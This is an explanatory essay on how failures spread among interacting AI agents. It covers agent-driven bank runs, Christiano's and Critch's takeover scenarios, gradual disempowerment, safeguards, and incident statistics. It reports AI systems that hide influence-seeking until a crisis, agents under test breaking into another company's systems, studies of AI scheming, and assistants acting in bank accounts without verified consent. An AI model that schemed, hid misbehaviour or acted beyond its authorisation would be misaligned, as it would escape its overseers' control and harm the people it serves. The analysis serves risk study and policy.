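The simplest way for a failure to spread is through a shared supplier. A bank and a court may have nothing in common except their cloud provider, as Google's London outage showed. The Bank of England adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could help attackers find a weakness that many firms share and disrupt all of them. The Bank expects its powers over critical suppliers to cover only some of the risks from advanced AI. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, has also drawn attention to the concentration of technology providers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

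Failures can also spread between fields when one system's output becomes another's input. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes. Many traders blamed programs that scan headlines and sell without waiting for confirmation. The programs had probably worked as designed, but their designers had assumed that posts from a news agency's account would be genuine.

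When agents delegate work to other agents, they form longer chains. An assistant that looks for a better savings account might pay a second agent for a rating, and that agent might buy its data from a third. The National's *AI could soon handle more than half of crypto transactions* (2026) reports that a marketplace run by Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, had 9,000 agents that could trade with one another by the end of June. Circle supports payments as small as a millionth of a dollar, which would make such small purchases practical. But an important condition, such as "don't touch the rent money", can get lost when one agent hands work to the next. If this happens 5% of the time at each handover, the condition will be missing after five handovers in about 23% of cases.

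Banks already have trouble telling whom an AI agent is acting for. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this problem on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said that large banks report AI assistants trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts. The banks cannot check whether the assistants are genuine or whether the customers agreed. Barr named no banks and did not say how many incidents there had been, so the size of the problem is unknown.

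A failure in one field can also affect another if both rely on the same emergency responders. Suppose a security company serves 40 clients and can handle three emergencies at once. If each client has an emergency on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the company will be short of staff about once in four years. If a shared flaw hits all 40 on the same day, 37 have to wait. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, told the G20's finance ministers and central bankers that firms should prepare for simultaneous disruptions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fsb*.

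Financing also links fields, but this channel is easy to confuse with the others. The Bank of England's November warning that AI is making stress more likely to spread through the financial system was partly about how companies pay for AI. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of investment-grade bonds issued worldwide. Barr pointed to circular arrangements, according to Infobae. Chipmakers and large technology providers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips from their investors.

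If investors lost confidence in AI, lenders that had never used an agent could lose money. That would not be a multi-agent failure, because it could happen without any agent acting. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents cited AI as a risk to the financial system. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings among their worries, so the figure is weak evidence of risk from interacting agents. A financial shock could still make an agent-driven failure worse by weakening banks beforehand.

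### A bank run in minutes

Barr described one way in which ordinary customers' agents could bring down a bank. An agent could notice that another bank pays more interest, or that its own bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. Combined with the fake crowds that already exist on social media, the whole chain would look like this:

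1. Somebody posts a false report that a bank is about to fail. (Observed.)
2. Fake accounts repeat it, and ranking systems show it to more people. (Observed with other false stories.)
3. Customers' AI assistants read the report and treat it as a reason to leave. (Conjecture.)
4. The assistants move the deposits without asking their owners first. (Assistants have tried to act in accounts, but there is no known case of a mass withdrawal.)
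5. The bank runs out of cash before it can borrow more. (Observed with human customers only.)
6. Other assistants conclude that similar banks are in danger and leave those too. (Observed with human customers only.)

A false report can start a bank run without AI. In May 2019, rumours on WhatsApp that Britain's Metro Bank was about to close led customers to queue at London branches to empty their safe deposit boxes, though the bank survived.

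The third step is the most doubtful. A good assistant might check the bank's own statement and ignore the rumour. The language models in the simulation by Anand and colleagues similarly stayed with sound funds. But if most customers use the same few models, one model's mistake could move a large share of the deposits. EconoTimes reports that Barr made a similar point about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

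Deposit insurance should also discourage many customers from withdrawing their money. The American government insures up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most people would lose nothing if their bank failed. But Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, expects agents to move money faster and for smaller gains, according to El Balad's *سنغافورة تحذر من مخاطر مالية جديدة مع توسع استخدام وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*. An assistant might even move insured money to avoid losing access to it for a day.

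Agents could weaken a bank before any rumour appears. Banks profit from customers who leave savings at low interest because moving them is a nuisance. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, expects agents to end this. Customers would gain, but banks would lose some stability as well as profit, because the same inertia keeps deposits in place during a scare.

The fifth step has a close precedent. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later, regulators closed Signature Bank, where customers had also rushed to withdraw money. BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* points out that smartphone banking and social networks sped up the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank considerably. Agents would speed up such a run further by removing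 the time people need to react.

The speed of withdrawals can decide whether a bank survives, even if customers withdraw the same amount in the end. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash, and needs a day to borrow more. If customers worried by a rumour withdraw $0.5 billion an hour, they take $12 billion in the first day and the bank survives. If their AI assistants move $20 billion in 20 minutes, the cash runs out after 15 minutes. At the slower rate, withdrawals would also reach $20 billion after 40 hours, but by then the bank could have borrowed money, denied the rumour and perhaps stopped the run.

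Barr had earlier proposed a way to shorten the wait. He wanted large banks to pledge assets to the Federal Reserve in advance, equal to 40% of their uninsured deposits, and small banks 25%, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*. If half of the deposits in the example were uninsured, the bank would have pledged $20 billion of assets. It could borrow against them almost at once and would probably survive the assistants' withdrawals. The proposal was a response to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but it would work regardless of who or what withdraws the money.

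Estimates of how fast such a run would move are guesses. Barr speaks of minutes, while the economist Simon Johnson told a congressional subcommittee that deposits could leave in seconds, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. The payment system limits the speed, since many ordinary American transfers take a day or more to settle, though instant payments take seconds. An assistant that has to ask its owner before each transfer can move money only as fast as the owner responds. Barr wants banks to verify the owner's consent for each action, which would largely remove the fourth step.

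Only the parts of this chain that people and social media can produce without agents have happened. That makes the run plausible but gives no basis for estimating how likely it is. Barr was speaking in a personal capacity, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

### Christiano's slow failure and sudden failure

Some researchers have argued that failures could compound across society until people lose control of it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, describes how this could happen either slowly or suddenly.

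Christiano calls the slow failure "going out with a whimper". Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, but trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly, and many important goals are hard to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel informed than to inform them. As automated systems take over more of the economy and government, the measured results keep improving while the real ones get worse. People may sense that something is wrong, but systems that are good at persuasion also shape what they believe, so their attempts at reform address the wrong problems.

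In his account of sudden failure, developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence will score well as long as good behaviour is the best way to gain it. Society comes to depend on many such systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail. Those failures push other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, so they fail too. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread breakdown, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well. They wouldn't need to coordinate, because the same crisis would change the incentives for all of them.

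This sudden failure combines a correlated failure with a cascade across fields, but it isn't purely a multi-agent failure, since some systems already have goals that nobody intended. The argument depends most on the assumption that people won't correct the problem while they still can. Christiano expects smaller disasters first, such as an automated company that steals its customers' money, which would give people a reason to act. He worries that fixing the misbehaviour people can see may favour systems that are better at hiding it.

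The economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) is probably the strongest reply to Christiano's slow failure scenario. Economists have long studied employees and advisers who know more than the people they work for. Such agents often keep some benefit for themselves, but Hanson saw nothing in this research to suggest that employers lose everything when agents become smarter. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the same research provides little evidence for or against Christiano, because its models rarely cover agents far more capable than their employers. Hanson's reply therefore shows that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from ordinary economics, but not that it is wrong.

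In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many agents departed from their developer's intentions at the same time, which makes one part of Christiano's sudden failure scenario easier to believe than it was in 2019. But his scenario requires this to happen among different systems across the economy, not just in one developer's test.

### Firms that trade with each other

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how automated companies could grow beyond human control without a crisis or a system that secretly seeks influence. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it replace the managers because automated companies negotiate and deliver faster. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Eventually this "production web" can supply itself and no longer needs human workers or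 customers. It keeps growing and uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people realize what is happening, they depend on the web too much to shut it down.

Critch's premises are that automation gives firms an advantage, that competition rewards firms for using it, and that a group of automated firms can become self-sufficient. The argument depends most heavily on his claim that the process continues even if individual firms change. If one firm's owners insist on human control, a less careful rival takes over its business, so improving any single firm, or aligning any single AI system, does not change the outcome.

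Christiano disputed this in the discussion below Critch's post. He argued that if each firm's AI really served its owners, it would protect their long-term interests, including their survival and control of their property. Owners with such help could compete without giving up control. In his view, if the world ends as Critch describes, people have failed to align the individual systems, whatever else went wrong.

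A made-up example shows where they disagree. Suppose 100 firms can each raise profits by 5% by dropping human review, but each firm that does so lowers every firm's profits, including its own, by 0.1%. A firm that drops review alone gains 4.9%. If all 100 do it, each gains 5% but loses 10%, so everyone is worse off. An honest AI adviser would tell its firm to drop review and also to support a rule that stops everybody from doing so. Christiano is right that aligned advisers help a great deal if firms and governments can agree on the rule and enforce it. Otherwise, good advice to each firm doesn't prevent the loss.

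Agents now trade with each other, but the scale of that trade is little evidence for or against Critch's forecast. Circle's figure of 9,000 is the number of agents able to trade, not the amount they trade. The National reports that Felix Fan, who runs the crypto company Trust Wallet, predicts that more than half of blockchain transactions will go through AI within a few years. He has a stake in that forecast, and it would include purchases that agents make for people. Critch's web would require firms whose suppliers and customers are both automated and whose profits no longer depend on people at any point in the chain.

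### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from firms to culture and the state. Its first premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. The other two premises are that AI will be able to take over most of these roles and that competition will push institutions to let it.

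People would still have formal powers, such as votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to weaken because losing influence in one field makes it harder to resist losing it in others. Companies that no longer depend on human workers could spend more on lobbying, and the state could allow further automation because its taxes came from AI profits instead of wages. Media written mostly by AI could make all this seem normal, and none of it requires any AI system to disobey anyone.

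The argument depends most on the claim that people's formal powers fade once institutions stop needing them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes, which often makes them less responsive. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Politicians in many countries are also careful not to offend pensioners, who no longer work. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has yet been through a period in which almost nobody's work was needed.

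Ryan Greenblatt replied, citing Christiano's answer to Critch, that such a failure is implausible if developers can easily align each AI system with its designers' intentions. He worries more that a small group of people could use AI to seize power. His argument about alignment is the strongest reply because it's unclear what would stop people with capable, loyal advisers from noticing the trend and resisting it. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that an AI loyal to a company or ministry will serve that institution even when its interests differ from the public's. The disagreement is therefore partly about whom the advisers would be loyal to, which alignment research alone can't settle.

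### Collapse and drift would look different

People would notice a bank run driven by AI agents within the hour, but they would have no time to respond. There might be few warnings in the years beforehand, because similar agents that fail together can look reliable until they fail. A gradual loss of human influence would leave plenty of time to respond, but nobody could identify a particular day when it happened. Incident counts might even fall as automated services improved, and many people would welcome each step.

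A gradual loss of human skills can also make a sudden failure worse. Suppose the number of people who could run a country's payment system by hand falls by 10% a year because nobody needs them. After ten years, only about 35% remain, and there may have been no incidents in that time. A breakdown that the country could have handled at the start would now last much longer, even though the machines are no less reliable.

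## What could keep failures rare or small?

An AI-driven bank run or a gradual loss of human control becomes likely only if safeguards fall behind as agents spread. People have made several dangerous technologies much safer while using them far more, which is some reason to think safeguards will keep up.

### Are accidents built in?

Since the 1980s, social scientists have argued over whether people can prevent accidents in complicated technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of such a system affect one another in unplanned ways, and they are so tightly coupled that one event follows another before anyone can step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's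 structure, not because they happen often. He also warned that extra safety devices can cause accidents, since they add more interacting parts.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied organizations that ran such systems with very few serious accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, spare people and equipment, and a culture of welcoming bad news. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

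The two views are partly compatible, because Perrow's argument implies that the accident rate can't reach zero, and the Berkeley group showed that it can be very low. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views on near misses with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow, partly because military units had reasons to hide their mistakes.

The Berkeley findings are hard to apply to AI agents because everyone on an aircraft carrier answers to one captain, while nobody has authority over, for example, the pricing agents of rival shops. AWS did have that authority when two copies of its own program collided, so it could switch the program off worldwide.

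### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is probably the most encouraging precedent. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, yet the deadliest year is still 1972, when more than 2,000 people died. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

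The overall accident rate has improved much less. It was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 1.31 in IATA's full report. These figures understate progress somewhat because damage above $1 million generally counts as an accident, and that threshold has not changed since 2005 despite inflation. Fewer accidents can also cause more harm. Accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, mostly because of two crashes.

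Several conditions that helped aviation improve hold only partly for AI agents. One is investigation. A treaty obliges governments to investigate aviation accidents and publish what they learn, although IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the requirements. No comparable treaty covers failures between AI agents, and AWS and Waymo wrote the main accounts of their own failures.

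Airlines and pilots also share reports of near misses, but the reports help only if somebody acts on them. Airliners carry a device that detects another aircraft on a collision course and coordinates with that aircraft's device, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided because one crew followed a controller's order that contradicted the device. Japan asked the UN's aviation agency to make clear which instruction had priority. The agency had not done so by July 2002, when the same conflict caused two aircraft to collide over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Pilots must now follow the device. Perrow could point out that a safety device contributed to the crash, and his critics could reply that a simple rule fixed the problem.

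Aviation also changes slowly. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects many later flights. AI companies replace their models within months, so what investigators learn about one model may not apply to the next.

Finally, an airline that causes a crash usually has to pay for it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains that harm in transport is fairly easy to trace to a product, which gives the company a strong reason to prevent it. With social media, even researchers disagree about which harms the ranking systems cause. Failures between agents will often be harder to trace, as with social media. It would be hard to say which of the two Amazon sellers was responsible for the $23 million book, since neither seller's pricing rule was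 harmful by itself.

### Pausing the market

After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic limits for individual shares. Since 2013, exchanges have generally had to keep trades in a large company's shares within 5% of the shares' average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Another rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

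The bands directly prevent trades at absurd prices, such as the one-cent trades of 2010. Halts give people time to notice that something is wrong. They have to be automatic because a fast cascade can grow very large before a person reacts. If each failure triggers an average of 1.2 more one second later, one failure leads to about 6 new ones in the tenth second and about 56,000 in the sixtieth.

But a limit can also attract prices towards it. Suppose the market closes for the day once it has fallen 7%, and it is already down 5%. A fund that needs cash today has a reason to sell before trading stops. If many funds do this, their selling closes the market. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, when its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after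 a 7% fall. On the fourth day, the market reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt. Regulators suspended the rules that night.

Studies of ordinary trading days disagree about whether prices speed up as they approach a price limit, which is called the magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction. Perhaps traders don't rush if they know they will soon be able to trade again.

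Breeden has raised the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. It would probably contain a crash, but agents that all knew the threshold could rush to sell before the halt, and so trigger it faster than people do. A regulator could reduce the incentive to rush by keeping the halt short.

Halts are harder to use outside markets because stopping can be dangerous. Pausing trading in a share for five minutes harms hardly anyone, but a robotaxi that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. Virginia's data centres endangered the grid by disconnecting from it.

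### Limits on the agents themselves

Manheim reviews several ways to make the agents themselves safer, and doubts that any of them would be enough.

Making agents optimize less hard could prevent some failures. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" ranks the possible actions and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth, instead of always taking the best. Manheim thinks this can stop an agent from exploiting others or accidentally pushing a metric too far. It doesn't protect the agent from being exploited, and he doesn't expect it to prevent failures that arise from interaction. He may be too pessimistic about crowding, since agents that choose randomly between two services overload them less than agents that all reason their way to the same one.

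Designers can also try to guarantee safe behaviour, most drastically by cutting the agent off from the world. Manheim notes that this would prevent every interaction failure, but that nobody knows whether a capable agent would stay confined. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents under test broke into another company's systems, strengthens that doubt.

A narrower guarantee is possible where people understand the system well, as with self-driving cars. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. If the rear car reacts after one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres. A gap of 35 metres guarantees that the rear car won't hit the front car, whatever the front car's software does. Manheim points out that this works because the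 physics of collisions is essentially fully understood, which is not true of most fields. The guarantee also covers only collisions, so it would not have prevented Waymo cars from blocking junctions in San Francisco.

Human supervision is another option, but in 2019 Manheim already considered it infeasible in many systems. Breeden likewise said in 2026 that a person was unlikely to be able to check every action of a financial agent realistically. A fixed safeguard can sometimes replace the person. If the Amazon sellers had capped their prices at $500, their loop would have ended within a week.

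Aligning each agent's goals more closely with human values would help too, but Manheim argues that these values are so complex that other agents will always find something to exploit. He also expects constant pressure to put performance before safety, since safer systems tend to be slower. Overall, he judges that many of these failures can be "mitigated, though not eliminated", which is a weaker claim than his prediction that the problems will inevitably worsen.

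### Names, licences and separate markets

If no agent is safe enough by itself, people can also regulate the places where agents meet. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent digital identity and a set of signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a certificate stating that a seller's agent had completed its past deals honestly. A buyer's agent would check the signature and rely on the certificate only if it trusted the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules. They could also ban deals with unregistered agents, a proposal for which the paper cites Alan Chan and co-authors, among others.

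Verifying identities would help most when the failure depends on not knowing who is acting. Banks could check whether an AI assistant represents a customer. A social network could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, which would make it much harder for one operator to fake a crowd. But identity checks would have done little in Virginia, where the problem was that the grid company didn't know how the data centres counted voltage dips. Credentials based on past behaviour are also a poor guide to rare events, since the fast traders of May 2010 had behaved the same way on the quiet days before the crash.

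Tomašev and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, also propose partly separating agent markets from the human economy to keep a crash among agents from spreading. For example, agents could have their own currency, with supervised exchange for ordinary money. This separation should lower the rate at which failures cross between fields. In the earlier example of banks and online media, halving that rate was enough to make cascades tend to die out.

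Keeping an agent market separate from the human economy is difficult because a completely separate market would be useless and every connection is profitable for somebody. The paper acknowledges that no single company or government controls how separate the two economies are. It predicts that, without a joint decision, a large and poorly separated agent economy will emerge by accident.

### Deliberately different models

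Regulators could also require variety among agents so that fewer of them fail together. The benefit depends on how different the models are and how reliable each one is. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents had an average of 10 failures a day. The standard deviation was about 74 with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models. In the same study, a small model's failures had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the others. If that model replaced half of the agents and was just as reliable, the standard deviation would fall to about 56. If it failed twice as often, the standard deviation would be about 68 and the average would rise to 15, so most of the benefit would disappear.

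Choosing leading models from different companies would avoid that loss of quality, but it hardly lowered the correlation in that study. It may be easier to vary what the agents do. Data centres could wait different lengths of time before disconnecting, and home batteries could choose their charging hour at random. Agents that must match one another need less variation, as the drivers who blocked an ambulance showed.

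### Is adoption slow enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor give the broadest argument for expecting safeguards to keep up. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects arrive over decades because people have to build products, change how they work and learn to avoid the risks. The productivity gains from electricity appeared almost 40 years after the first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

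Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because each round of road testing had to be safe before developers could expand it. Slow adoption gives regulators time to respond, as they did with trading halts after the 2010 flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They also concede that very rapid adoption would make regulation harder, so they recommend tracking adoption closely.

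Slow adoption could limit failures, and the evidence from 2026 points to slow adoption in finance, where hardly any of the British firms surveyed gave agents broad autonomy. But agents joined the forum Moltbook in huge numbers within days. Adoption seems to be slow where a mistake would seriously harm the adopter and much faster where it would do little harm.

Many of 2026's incidents bypassed cautious adopters, which is a problem for the argument that their caution will limit failures. The attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test, the influence campaigns came from operators who wanted to deceive people, and banks had to deal with AI assistants that their customers had chosen. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations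 to adopt anything. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. Their main precedent is computer security, where automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders could use them on their own systems first. The transition was rough, and for a time teenagers could take major websites offline. In the follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done too little to make society resilient to AI.

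Resilience would limit the severity of failures more than their number. For example, Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. She also suggests that important firms might need a completely separate backup, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch.

### Agents that bargain

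Agents might also prevent some failures by reaching agreements that take people too much time and effort to negotiate. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. In Krier's example, a family's agent asks a high price for diesel lorries to use its street because a child has asthma. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option.

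The saving could be large when many parties are involved. If 60 data-centre owners each needed a separate agreement with every other owner, there would be 1,770 agreements. At $10,000 in legal fees each, they would cost $17.7 million. Krier expects agents to reduce such a fee to pennies, and at five cents per agreement, the total would be under $90. The number of pairs would still grow faster than the number of agents, but the agreements would be affordable.

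*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that agents will cut these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. Both are forecasts, and experiments on cooperation between agents give them mixed support at best.

Krier concedes that courts must still enforce the agreements and that somebody must first decide whether people have a right to quiet or a right to make noise. He also accepts that pricing cannot deal with catastrophes such as a man-made pandemic, which the state has to prevent.

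A more basic limit is that people can bargain only over problems they know about. Coordination requires somebody to anticipate or notice the conflict, a point Manheim takes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and forests. Easy negotiation wouldn't have helped Virginia's data centres before July 2024, because apparently nobody knew that their settings conflicted with the grid's. Easy bargaining could even make collusion worse, since two shops' agents could use it to agree on a high price. A law against such agreements would help only if somebody could see what the agents had agreed.

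### How fast safeguards would have to improve

The number of failures rises if exposure grows faster than safeguards reduce the failure rate. The table shows how large that reduction must be each year to keep the number of incidents level.

| Yearly growth in exposure | Yearly cut in the incident rate that keeps incidents level |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 90% |

Aviation reduced its rate of fatal accidents by about 5% a year between the two periods that IATA compared. If agents improved at that pace while their interactions doubled every year, there would be about 320 times as many incidents after nine years. Aviation improved faster when jets were new and there were easier problems to fix, and agents may be at a similar stage. But to keep incidents from increasing, agents would have to halve their failure rate per interaction every year, which is about ten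 times aviation's recent annual reduction.

Safeguards also have to offset tighter coupling between agents. In the earlier cascade example, a failure has a 5% chance of passing to each contact, so the branching ratio is 0.9 when each agent has 18 contacts. Halving that chance would keep the ratio at 0.9 with 36 contacts per agent, but with 40 it would reach 1 again.

Safeguards also prevent more failures if they arrive quickly. American regulators introduced the first trading halts for individual shares within about six weeks of the 2010 crash, and Waymo changed its system about as quickly after the San Francisco power cut. In Virginia, grid operators will probably wait about three years for rules on how data centres handle voltage dips. If exposure doubled every year, a three-year delay would mean eight times as many incidents a year by the time a rule took effect.

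## Do incident records already show growth?

If agents' exposure is growing faster than safeguards improve, records of AI incidents should eventually show it. The best-known counts have risen steeply in recent years, but they cover every kind of harm from AI, and most of that harm has little to do with interaction between systems.

### Editors and software

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, takes its main figures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020. People submit cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and editors decide which to include. The database has 362 incidents for 2025, 55% more than the 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports a 56.4% rise the year before.

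The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to identify incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could occur) and unrelated news. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and an average of 326 a month over six months. The monitor finds almost as many incidents in a month as the editors' database does in a year.

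More recent figures from the editors' database count new records, regardless of when the event happened. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 for August to October 2025. Atherton's roundups for the next three quarters list 108, 109 (in the May 2026 roundup) and 148 (in the August 2026 roundup).

### No usable count of interaction failures

The OECD defines an incident as harm that results directly or indirectly from "one or more AI systems", so its monitor can include a failure between several agents. Its labels for each entry include industry, type of harm, people affected and degree of autonomy, but none seems to show whether systems interacted. Searching for "agents" doesn't isolate these failures, because it also turns up research. For example, OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) is an entry about tests of interacting agents,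 which the monitor classed as a hazard because nobody had come to harm.

The AI Incident Database's tag for agents marks the presence of an agent, not an interaction between agents. The database's *AI agent systems* page includes, for example, a spying campaign in which people used Claude Code to break into computers. The database also uses a list of 23 risks from researchers at MIT, but none of the risks is about several systems. Its *MIT* page lists 261 incidents under failures and limitations of AI systems, and all but eight of them have the label "lack of capability or robustness".

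A newer version of the MIT list includes "multi-agent risks", according to a presentation published by NIST, the American standards agency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a list of 24 risks to reclassify cases from the AI Incident Database, but still puts the overwhelming majority of system failures under lack of capability or robustness. A language model does the classifying, and the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that people have spot-checked the results but have not yet completed a systematic validation study.

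One of these projects has a suitable category, but none offers a reliable count over time, so the trend that Manheim predicted is not being measured.

Somebody could try to build such a count from the existing records, but it would take a lot of work. In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, possible cases are scattered across different groups. Software that allegedly helped petrol stations coordinate their prices is under economic harms, a collision involving two Waymo cars is under robotics, and a trading bot that a user manipulated through the chatbot Grok is under agents and cybersecurity. Their titles alone don't establish whether interaction caused the harm.

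Even a careful reader would miss failures between simpler programs, because the OECD counts a program as AI only if it infers from its input how to produce an output. The programs that interfered with each other at AWS and the controls that disconnected data centres in Virginia probably don't qualify, although both incidents are among the best-documented interaction failures.

### Why a rising count proves little

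The count can rise because journalists report a larger share of incidents, even if the number of incidents stays the same. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches the database rises from 15% to 23%. The count would rise from 150 to 230. The real count rose from about 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, so a fairly modest change in reporting could explain the whole increase. There is no evidence that it did, but we can't rule it out from the count alone.

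In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the number of incidents has grown, but incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news. This also suggests that media attention to AI affects the incident count. The smaller share doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because AI news could have grown for reasons unrelated to safety, such as investment.

One study tried to separate misconduct from publicity by examining more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a secondhand summary, the study found 698 credible cases of scheming by AI systems. Such cases became 4.9 times as frequent over the period, while online discussion of scheming grew by a factor of 1.7. If these figures are right, growing attention explains only part of the rise. The remaining increase, almost threefold, could still come from people using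 agents more. The study also looked for misconduct by AI systems, which need not involve interaction between agents.

Editors' choices also affect the count. About 15 of the 148 records that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. He had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched past local news coverage for more. Those records account for more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

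Records compiled by software have different problems, such as counting one event more than once. The OECD's monitor is likely to list an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. For 12 September 2026, the monitor has one entry about AI executives calling for slower development and another about two of the same executives agreeing to slow down. It classes both as hazards, although they describe much the same news and no accident had happened.

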